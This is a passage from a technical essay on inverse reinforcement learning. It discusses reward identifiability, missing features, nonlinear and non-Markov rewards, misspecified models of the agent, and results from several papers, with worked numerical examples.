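The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in slope, which are often a symptom of overfitting and make the cost hard to optimise again later. The second applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the robot nears its goal, although the formula as printed penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the robot failed without the first penalty. The second helped in three of four settings. Both build in assumptions about the task, and the second would be wrong for a task with no end point, such as keeping to a lane.

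On a real robot, the method learned to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. On the dish task, the controller trained together with the cost and a controller trained afterwards on the finished cost both succeeded every time. For pouring, Finn and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations and measured the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two new cup positions. The controller trained together with the cost scored 84.7%, and the one trained afterwards scored 34%. The researchers explain that the cost was accurate only near the trajectories they had sampled, and they note that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. This is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it leaves no reward to transfer or interpret.

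### What convergence to a global optimum means

None of this guarantees that training finds the best network in the class. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, prove such a guarantee for very wide networks. Their reward has one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$r_\theta(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\theta_j^\top x),$$

where $x$ is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action. The signs $b_j$ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the weights $\theta_j$, which start at random values.

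The derivative of the reward with respect to $\theta_j$ is $b_jx/m$ when unit $j$ is on, meaning $\theta_j^\top x>0$, and zero otherwise. In a very wide network, each unit's weights have to change only a little to fit the data, so most units stay on or off for the same inputs as at the start. The derivative is therefore nearly constant, and the reward is nearly linear in $\theta$, with a long vector of random features. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, this makes the min-max objective concave up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. Width also makes the trap in the lane example very unlikely. A single unit has an even chance of starting off for a given input, but the chance that 20 units all start off is about one in a million.

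The proof needs three assumptions:

- Under every policy, the distribution of visited states settles quickly to a long-run distribution.
- The soft value update brings any two candidate $Q$-functions closer together, so it has a single solution.
- The inputs do not bunch up on the boundary where a unit switches on or off.

Under these conditions, an algorithm that alternates one step of soft $Q$-learning with one update of the reward gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, plus an error that shrinks with network width, in on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ steps. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this bound on the number of steps by 256.

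A global optimum here means the parameters with the highest likelihood on the recorded data. The guarantee applies to a regime in which a network's features stay close to their random starting values, so the theory describes a large linear model better than it describes a network that learns its own features. The theory also doesn't cover the experiments, which use two hidden layers of 64 units and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Trained on a single expert trajectory in four simulated locomotion tasks, the resulting policies scored between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's return, but these scores evaluate the policies rather than the rewards.

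Zhang and colleagues also claim that their algorithm recovers the true reward. What they bound is the gap in likelihood,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\theta^*$ are the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the fitted ones. The reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ has the same likelihood as the true reward, and so does the true reward plus a constant, so a gap of zero is compatible with a large error in the reward. Their result also assumes that the true reward of one action is already known, which rules out some of these alternatives but does not turn the bound into one on rewards.

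A model can fit the data almost perfectly and still misjudge the reward for a rare action. Suppose a driver runs a red light once in 10,000 times, and the fitted model predicts once in 100,000. For a single decision with $\lambda=1$, the model overstates the driver's aversion by $\ln 10\approx2.3$, but the expected log-likelihood falls by only 0.00014. The number of trajectories required by the bound is also an unreliable guide, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the network's width. For $\epsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$, 95% confidence and 1,000 hidden units, the bound requires less than one trajectory.

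### Estimation error in the reward itself

A bound on the reward needs a definite reward to aim at. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose one by convention. Every reward that yields the expert's policy $\pi$ has the form

$$R_f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]$$

for some function $f$ of the state. They pick the $f$ that makes the average squared reward smallest, with the average taken over the states and actions the expert visits.

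If the driver faces the same lane choice repeatedly, the reward is determined up to an added constant. The chosen reward is then 0.28 for the right lane and −1.11 for the left. The difference of 1.39 is correct, but a driver who gets 1.39 from the right lane and 0 from the left would produce the same data. Belomestny and colleagues state that their criterion selects one of the rewards that fit the data and does not remove the ambiguity.

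Their method first fits a policy to the data, as in behavioural cloning, and then computes the chosen reward from that policy. The second step does not amplify the errors of the first by more than a logarithmic factor, provided that the transitions and the expert's visit frequencies are known. If they have to be estimated, further error terms appear. For sparse neural networks fitted to $N$ recorded steps, the average squared error in the reward shrinks as

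$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the expert's $Q$-function, with $\beta=2$ corresponding roughly to bounded second derivatives. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this dependence on $N$ in the worst case, apart from logarithms.

For fixed features, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about ten times as much data. Under the new rate with $\beta=2$, it takes 100 times as much with four state variables and about 56 million times as much with 27. The average is also weighted by the expert's visits, so the error of 2.3 about red lights would add only about 0.0005 to it.

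### Teaching the features separately

The worst case covers every function of a given smoothness, but a reward that depends on only a few quantities is far easier to learn if the learner knows which ones. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person teaches a robot the quantities one at a time, and the robot uses demonstrations only to learn how to combine them.

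The person teaches a feature with traces, which are short movements along which the feature's value falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away, without having to put a number on any position. A small network $\phi$ then learns to rank each state $s$ in a trace above every later state $s'$, using the probability

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

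A second term in the loss pushes the starting points of all traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. Ten traces of the average length, 31 states, give 4,650 ordered pairs of states and 90 pairs of starting points or end points that should have equal values. The reward is then a weighted sum of the learned features, with the weights fitted using the linear gradient.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a seven-jointed arm whose raw state was 27 position coordinates plus the orientation of the hand. An experienced teacher could convey the height above the table or the distance to a laptop with four traces. Ten traces gave only a rough version of a more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects. Spurious correlations made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave each feature network only one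 of the two.

The researchers then compared their rewards with a neural reward trained by maximum entropy directly on the 27 coordinates. The true reward was an equal combination of one, two or three features. The neural reward received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, while their method received ten traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations. Their rewards were closer to the true one overall ($F(1,535)=148.8$, $p<0.0001$). The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because across all three tasks the robot's trajectories from their rewards did not score significantly better under the true reward than those from the neural reward. The difference was significant only when they repeated the analysis without the one-feature task.

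Twelve volunteers with technical backgrounds also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot. When the robot lacked only one feature, the volunteers' version of it led to more accurate rewards than the neural baseline did ($F(1,62)=41.2$, $p<0.0001$). When all the features came from volunteers, they gave no reliable advantage. The baseline had better data in these comparisons, since an expert had recorded its demonstrations on the physical arm.

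In every test, the true reward was a weighted sum of the same features that the teachers had set out to teach. The experiments show that having the right features reduces the amount of data needed, but they don't test whether people can work out which features they care about. Bobu and colleagues add a check for missing features. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it, the robot computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something outside the robot's feature set, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

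### A linear last layer on a frozen network

Features can also come from a network trained beforehand on another objective. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) train a network, freeze every layer except the last, and then learn only the last layer's weights $w$. The reward is $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ are the outputs of the last frozen layer. They aim to infer a posterior distribution over $w$, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights given the data, whereas the methods above return a single best fit.

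Bayesian IRL usually draws samples from the posterior by proposing new weights many thousands of times and computing the likelihood of the demonstrations for each proposal. Each likelihood requires the optimal policy for the proposed reward, which for a video game can take hours or days of training. Brown and colleagues avoid this by using different data, namely judgements that one demonstration is better than another. The probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ beats $\tau_i$ is

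$$\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_i}+e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}},\qquad\Phi_i=\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\phi(s),$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the reliability of the judgements. No policy appears in this formula. Because the last layer is linear, the totals $\Phi_i$ need computing only once, and each proposal then costs one short multiplication per trajectory. Drawing 100,000 samples took five minutes on a laptop.

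The samples also give a range for the return of any policy. A policy with feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ has return $w^\top\mu(\pi)$ under each sampled $w$, and the fifth percentile of these values is a cautious estimate of the policy's return. Brown and colleagues use such bounds to flag policies that may be exploiting errors in the learned reward.

An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), tested the method on five Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations per game and the game scores hidden. Policies trained on the most probable reward scored higher on average than the best demonstration in every game except Seaquest.

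The posterior covers uncertainty about $w$ but not about the frozen features. Suppose the features include speed but not the lane, and the right lane is always 10 km/h slower. For the driver who likes the right lane and is indifferent to speed, Bayesian inference from 10,000 lane choices with a broad prior would put the weight on speed at $-0.139\pm0.0025$ per km/h. More data of the same kind would narrow this range without correcting the error.

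## How expressive the reward class must be

More data does not correct a fit that lacks a feature the agent cares about. The usual advice is to search a richer class of rewards, typically neural networks. The argument for this advice has three premises:

1. The agent's true reward may not be a weighted sum of the features the designer chose.
2. If it isn't, a linear fit gets the weights wrong, even for the features the designer included.
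3. A neural network can learn from data whatever the designer left out.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Suppose a cook wants either lemon or vinegar in a salad dressing, but not both. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the dressing contains lemon and $x_2$ be 1 if it contains vinegar. The reward is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No linear reward $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ can represent this. For any weights, the rewards of the two one-ingredient dressings have the same sum, $2\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2$, as the rewards of the plain dressing and the dressing with both ingredients, but the true sums are 2 and 0. The best least-squares fit over the four dressings is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on each one.

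Maximum likelihood gives the same result. With all four dressings on offer and $\lambda=1$, the cook picks each good one 37% of the time and each bad one 13% of the time. Lemon and vinegar then each appear in half the choices. A model with zero weights predicts the same frequencies, so the gradient is zero at those weights. The fitted model gives every dressing a probability of 25%, and anyone reading its weights would conclude that the cook doesn't care about lemon or vinegar.

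Adding the product of the two features repairs the fit, since the true reward is exactly

$$r=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2.$$

A network with two hidden units can also represent it, as $\max(0,x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$. With 20 yes-or-no features, a designer could choose from 190 products of two features, and about a million products of any number of them.

Two of the grid worlds that Wulfmeier and colleagues used in 2015 have rewards of this kind. One of them, Objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. The reward is positive in cells within three steps of the first colour and two steps of the second, negative in cells near the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. The researchers generated demonstrations from the optimal policy with 30% random actions mixed in. They measured how much value under the true reward an agent lost by planning with the learned reward, both on the training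 map and on new random maps.

The network lost much less than the linear model. A Gaussian-process reward, which predicts a cell's reward from the rewards of cells with similar features, matched the network with fewer demonstrations. With irrelevant colours added, the network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process.

The other world, Binaryworld, is harder. Each cell is red or blue at random, and the features are the nine colours in the surrounding 3 by 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the two non-zero rewards are +1 and −1, the best weighted sum of the nine colours explains only about 5% of the variation in reward. The network reconstructed the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations. The Gaussian process did poorly because it assumes that similar blocks have similar rewards,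 but in Binaryworld, changing one cell's colour can turn the best reward into the worst.

Wulfmeier and colleagues built the true rewards in both experiments to be strongly nonlinear. The experiments therefore measure how much worse a linear class performs on such rewards, but they don't measure how often real rewards are like this. In Binaryworld, a designer who thought of counting blue cells could also have written the reward as a linear function of two features, "exactly four" and "exactly five".

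### When a feature is missing

A missing feature can distort the other weights even if the true reward is linear, as with the overtaking car in the first section. Suppose an agent accepts or rejects offers. Its true reward for accepting is $+2$ per unit of progress and $-1$ per unit of harm, and its reward for rejecting is 0. In the recordings, every offer brings either one unit of each or neither. Accepting an offer with both has a reward of 1, so at $\lambda=1$ the agent accepts it 73% of the time.

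A model whose only feature is progress fits these choices perfectly with a weight of 1. If an offer has one unit of progress and three of harm, the model still predicts 73% acceptance, but the true reward is $2-3=-1$, and the agent accepts only 27% of the time.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the missing feature is correlated with the features in the model. If only half the offers with progress bring harm, the agent accepts offers with progress 81% of the time on average, and the fitted weight is 1.42. If harm is equally common in offers with and without progress, occurring in half of each, a model with a constant term gives progress a weight of about 1.9, close to the true 2. The same agent therefore appears to value progress differently in different datasets, and such shifts in the weight are one sign that a feature is missing.

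Features chosen for a task tend to miss the residual reward. A designer modeling driving lists what driving requires, such as progress, speed and distance to obstacles. This list leaves out side effects (noise in a quiet street), norms (keeping right when the road is empty) and history (whether another driver has just given way). Omitting side effects is especially likely to bias the other weights, because an agent usually causes them while doing the task, so harm and progress rise together.

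A large comparison of reward classes suggests that missing features can matter more than nonlinearity. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes rewards fitted to 110 million recorded trips. The researchers compared four classes:

- a linear reward on features such as predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface;
- a neural network on the same kind of features;
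- a separate parameter for every link in the road graph, with a penalty that pushes these parameters towards zero;
- the sum of the network and the per-link parameters.

The table shows the share of trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the highest-reward route exactly matched the traveller's route. The learned rewards all come from the paper's algorithm, which models travellers as choosing the first few turns probabilistically and then taking the highest-reward route. The parameter counts are for the worldwide models.

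| Reward | Parameters | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | none learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | none learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Per-link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus per-link | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Replacing the linear reward with a network gained less than one percentage point. The per-link reward, which is also linear, with one yes-or-no feature per link, gained about four points for cars and five for two-wheelers. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that the shared features lacked. The network's advantage was also small under another algorithm, which models travellers as always taking the best route. There, the linear reward and the network both matched 42.4% of car trips, and the network matched 47.8%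 of two-wheeler trips against 46.9% for the linear reward.

The per-link parameters carry no information about roads outside the training data, and the evaluation didn't test new roads because it used the same ones in a later period. The per-link reward alone also modeled people's choices poorly. Its negative log-likelihood on car trips was 26.7, against 3.9 for the linear reward and 2.9 for the combination (lower is better). It often ranked the right route first, but it must have given a tiny probability to some of the other routes people took.

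### What a network learns from the right inputs

Suppose the designer of the offer model realises that harm matters and adds it as a feature. In the recordings, progress and harm are always equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient ascent from zero raises both weights at the same rate and stops at 0.5 each. Harm now counts as a benefit, so the offer with three units of harm gets a value of $0.5+1.5=2$. The predicted acceptance rate is 88%, which is further from the true 27% than the prediction without the harm feature.

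A network given both inputs has the same problem. The recordings determine only the difference between its outputs for an offer with both progress and harm and for an empty offer, and the rest depends on its starting weights. Offers that separate the two inputs help. If the agent also sees offers with progress and no harm, it accepts 88% of them, and a linear model then recovers the weights of 2 for progress and −1 for harm and predicts a 27% acceptance rate for the harmful offer.

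The network can still fit all three kinds of offer while assigning any value to three units of harm, because no offer in its training data has more than one. A richer reward class therefore needs more varied data than a linear one, at least when the linear model is correct.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when a reward model relies on accidental correlations. It compares such models to agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right. Those agents could mistake running right for the goal, which was to get the coin.

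Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested networks whose inputs contained everything the true reward depended on. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they wrote a true reward and used it to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a network on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the network's reward.

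| Task | Network's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing policy than to the one trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the policy training. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

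The reaching robot performed better as Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and velocities from the reward network's inputs, since these had no bearing on the true reward. Missing inputs also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to 97% success, but hiding the state of the food from the reward network cut this to 4% because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99% of the time.

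The scratching task is the clearest evidence that a network can fail to learn what the designer left out. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the inputs needed to compute this, but adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

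These rewards came from a fixed set of comparisons. Maximum-likelihood IRL is partly protected against such failures, because training would lower the reward for moving the spoon behind the head as soon as the model's policy did so. That protection covers only the training environments, so a reward that relies on an accidental correlation can still fail in a new one.

### Preferences that no reward on states and actions can express

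Every reward class so far assigns a number to the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it ignores how the agent reached that state. Some preferences do not fit this form, however expressive the class.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid whose task is to always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others. A smaller case shows why. There are two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action twice is also optimal. Like the cook's reward, this task depends on a product of two ingredients,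 but here the ingredients are choices made at different times, so no feature of a single state and action can contain their product.

An observer can easily infer the wrong reward for such an agent. Suppose the grid wraps around at its edges, and in each run the agent starts in a random cell, picks a direction at random and keeps to it. Over many runs, the observer sees each direction a quarter of the time in every cell. An agent with a reward of zero would choose every move at random, which matches these frequencies exactly. But its first ten moves would all share a direction in only about one run in 262,000, whereas the real agent's do in every run.

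A reward can favour repeating the previous move if the state includes that move. But a preference that depends on the last ten moves would need about a million times as many states. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

They also estimated how common it is for a task to be one that no Markov reward can express, by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people set, so these shares mean little outside these environments.

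Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single deterministic policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. But a Markov reward that also ranks the other policies correctly may not exist. An inferred reward can therefore reproduce an agent's behaviour and still misrepresent the trade-offs the agent would make.

One of their theorems bears directly on the sum of task reward and residual reward. If an agent combines several rewards into one ranking of policies, a single Markov reward can express that ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards can. An agent that treats safety as a constraint is an exception to the sum. Suppose it wants a safety total of at least 5. Below that level it prefers more safety, and above it more progress. It then prefers

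- a progress total of 4 with safety 5 to a progress total of 3 with safety 6, which requires a larger weight on progress than on safety;
- a progress total of 3 with safety 4 to a progress total of 4 with safety 3, which requires a larger weight on safety than on progress.

No weights satisfy both. A task reward plus a safety residual can at best approximate this agent near one level of safety.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent must remain able to do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In a known building, a designer could write this as an ordinary reward by penalising every room with no way back, but that reward would be wrong in a building where different doors lock. They prove that no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in all environments, unless the instruction doesn't depend on how the environment works.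 They add that such instructions are a natural way to express work on avoiding side effects. A residual reward inferred from an agent that avoids irreversible changes could therefore fit well in the environment where the agent was observed and fail in others.

### Wrong models of the agent

Inference can go wrong even when the reward class contains the true reward, if the observer misjudges what the agent can do, knows or plans. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, argue that good predictions give little protection against this. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal that gets the details wrong on two days predicts only 98. A method that selects for predictive accuracy would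 then choose the wrong reward, and would predict that the person keeps doing the boring task even if a short cut to the goal appears.

One objection is that people work towards goals in recognisable ways, so the right model should predict the details of their behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but note that the same expectation failed in language modelling, where models built on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple chain of words.

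A richer reward class can make this kind of error harder to notice. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that the person knew it was closed, the person seems to have wanted a walk. A linear reward whose only feature is getting a drink fits this trip badly, but a network can fit it perfectly by assigning a reward to walking to closed cafés.

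The remedy in such cases is a better model of how the agent chooses. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Under a model that assumed noisy but otherwise rational choice, the inferred probability that she didn't care about the task was high after six days. Under a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, that probability never became high.

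How accurate the model of choice has to be is partly a mathematical question. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, count an inference as successful if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, or, more strictly, ranks all policies the same way. With unlimited data, they find that

- a model of exact optimality is very sensitive to errors;
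- a model in which the agent chooses noisily now but values each action as if it would act optimally later tolerates at least moderate errors;
- the soft-optimal model falls between these two.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This only partly answers Steinhardt and Evans, because some errors in the model of choice are harmless, but an error about what an agent is planning for may well involve its discounting, which is not harmless to get wrong.

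Attempts to improve the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions have had mixed results, according to the survey of earlier work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning the reward and the model together, with a preference for simple explanations, always allows useless solutions.

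### Detecting a missing feature

A designer who can't list every feature can still look for signs that one is missing. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, described in the previous section, treats a push much larger than its known features can explain as such a sign. The same idea works for choices. The cook picks the four dressings 37%, 37%, 13% and 13% of the time, while the best linear model predicts 25% for each. A few hundred choices are enough to show that the model is wrong.

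A test of fit can reveal a missing feature only in situations where that feature makes a difference. In the original recordings of the offers, harm always comes with progress, so the progress-only model fits exactly and no test of fit on them can reveal the problem. Someone would have to think of making different offers. If the agent received twenty offers with one unit of progress and three of harm, the model would predict about 15 acceptances, but the agent would accept about 5.

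A network can also fit the cook's choices exactly, in which case the designer would never learn that the original features were inadequate. The Google Maps design still reveals some of these inadequacies, because a large per-link parameter marks a place where the shared features fail to explain what travellers do. In Nottingham, one such parameter added a large positive reward to a short stretch of road with a gate. The map listed the road as private because of the gate, although the gate is never closed, and the learned reward cancelled the resulting penalty.

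## Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart

Many rewards fit an agent's behaviour equally well even when the reward class contains every function of state and action, the agent is soft-optimal, and the observer has unlimited recordings. These conditions rule out all the errors in the previous section, but they don't remove this ambiguity.

### One free number per state

A soft-optimal agent chooses by comparing the $Q$-values of the actions in its current state. Adding 5 to the $Q$-value of every action in that state would not change its choices there. Its behaviour therefore shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how much the state is worth.

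Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description of the rewards that remain, the same family from which Belomestny and colleagues picked one by convention. Take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and pick any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward gives the agent both the policy $\pi$ and the value function $v$:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

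The formula follows from the softmax equations. A soft-optimal policy satisfies $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ and rearranging gives the formula with $v=V$, so every reward that produces $\pi$ has this form.

Conversely, suppose we choose any $v$ and define the reward by the formula. Setting $V=v$ gives $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)=v(s)$. So $v$ is the only solution of the soft value equations, and the resulting softmax policy is $\pi$.

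Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ reward numbers undetermined, one per state, and more recordings of the same agent can't reduce that number. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving an equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

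### Two rewards for one policy

An agent has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps it where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. The agent moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8, so it spends most of its time in B. The table shows two of the rewards that fit this policy, both with $v(A)=0$.

| Reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
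|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with $v(B)=0$ | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Deposit, with $v(B)=10$ | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 |

With the plain reward, both values are zero, so the $Q$-values equal the rewards. The better action in each state leads by 1.39, which gives it a probability of 0.8. For the deposit reward, we have to add 0.9 times the value of the next state:

$$Q(A,\text{stay})=-1.61+0=-1.61,\qquad Q(A,\text{move})=-9.22+9=-0.22,$$

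$$Q(B,\text{stay})=0.78+9=9.78,\qquad Q(B,\text{move})=8.39+0=8.39.$$

The leads are again 1.39, so the policy is the same. The values are also consistent, since $\log(e^{-1.61}+e^{-0.22})=0$ and $\log(e^{9.78}+e^{8.39})=10$.

Someone reading these rewards would describe two very different agents. Under the plain reward, the agent likes going to B and staying there, while under the deposit reward, moving to B is its worst action and leaving B is by far its best.

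### Potential shaping

The two rewards differ by a loss of 9 when the agent enters B and a gain of 10 on the next step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the gain is worth 9 at the time of entry, so it cancels the loss. If the agent stays in B, it gains 10 and loses 9 again on the same step, which explains the extra 1.

This is the potential shaping described in the first section, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. In the example, $\Phi=-v$.

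Ng and colleagues attach the deposit to the transition that actually occurs. The formula from Cao and colleagues averages over the next state in one environment, which makes the deposit a fixed amount for each action. The two versions can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the "move" button breaks, so the agent stays where it is whichever button it presses. A deposit on actual transitions would add the same amount to both buttons, so the agent in A would still press "move" 80% of the time, as it does under the plain reward. But the deposit reward in the table subtracts 9 for pressing "move" whether or not the button works, so the agent in A presses it only 0.05% of the time.

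Letting the reward depend on the next state avoids this problem but adds another ambiguity, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call $S'$-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If an action can lead to two states, we can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other without changing the average reward or the policy. The reward for an impossible transition can be anything. For example, while the button works, the agent's behaviour contains no information about the reward for pressing "move" and staying put.

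### Agents that maximise exactly

A strict maximiser reveals even less. Suppose an agent always moves from A and always stays in B. For this to be optimal at $\gamma=0.9$, the reward must satisfy

$$0.1\,r(A,\text{move})+0.9\,r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{stay})\ge0,$$

$$1.9\,r(B,\text{stay})-r(B,\text{move})-0.9\,r(A,\text{move})\ge0.$$

The first condition compares moving at once with waiting a step, and the second compares staying in B with leaving and coming back. For the soft-optimal agent, both left-hand sides equal 1.39, because the frequency of its deviations shows how much worse they are. The strict maximiser's behaviour shows only that neither side is negative. Every constant reward satisfies both conditions, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that fits.

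In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two parts for rewards that depend only on the state. They call the first part representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so they differ only in their units. This part also includes the constant reward, since no experiment can rule it out. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, which an observer can remove by watching the agent in well-chosen environments.

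If the observer can choose any transitions, a few environments are enough. Suppose the worst state has value 0, the best has value 1, and the agent remains in whatever state it reaches. We can find the value of a third state by offering the agent a choice between going there for certain and a lottery between the best and worst states. Each choice can halve the range of possible values, so ten environments determine the value to within about 0.001.

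### A second discount factor or environment

For a soft-optimal agent, two environments are often enough. Suppose we observe two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors, different transitions, or both. The formula holds for each agent with its own value function, and both versions must give the same reward:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

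This is one linear equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the $2|\mathcal{S}|$ values of $v_1$ and $v_2$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the environments differ enough, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains. With $T^i_a$ the transition matrix of agent $i$ for action $a$, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

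$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\\vdots&\vdots\\I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

The rank can never reach $2|\mathcal{S}|$, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. In the two-state example, let a second agent with $\gamma_2=0.5$ act in the same environment. The matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.5&0\\0&0.1&0&0.5\\1&-0.9&1&-0.5\\-0.9&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

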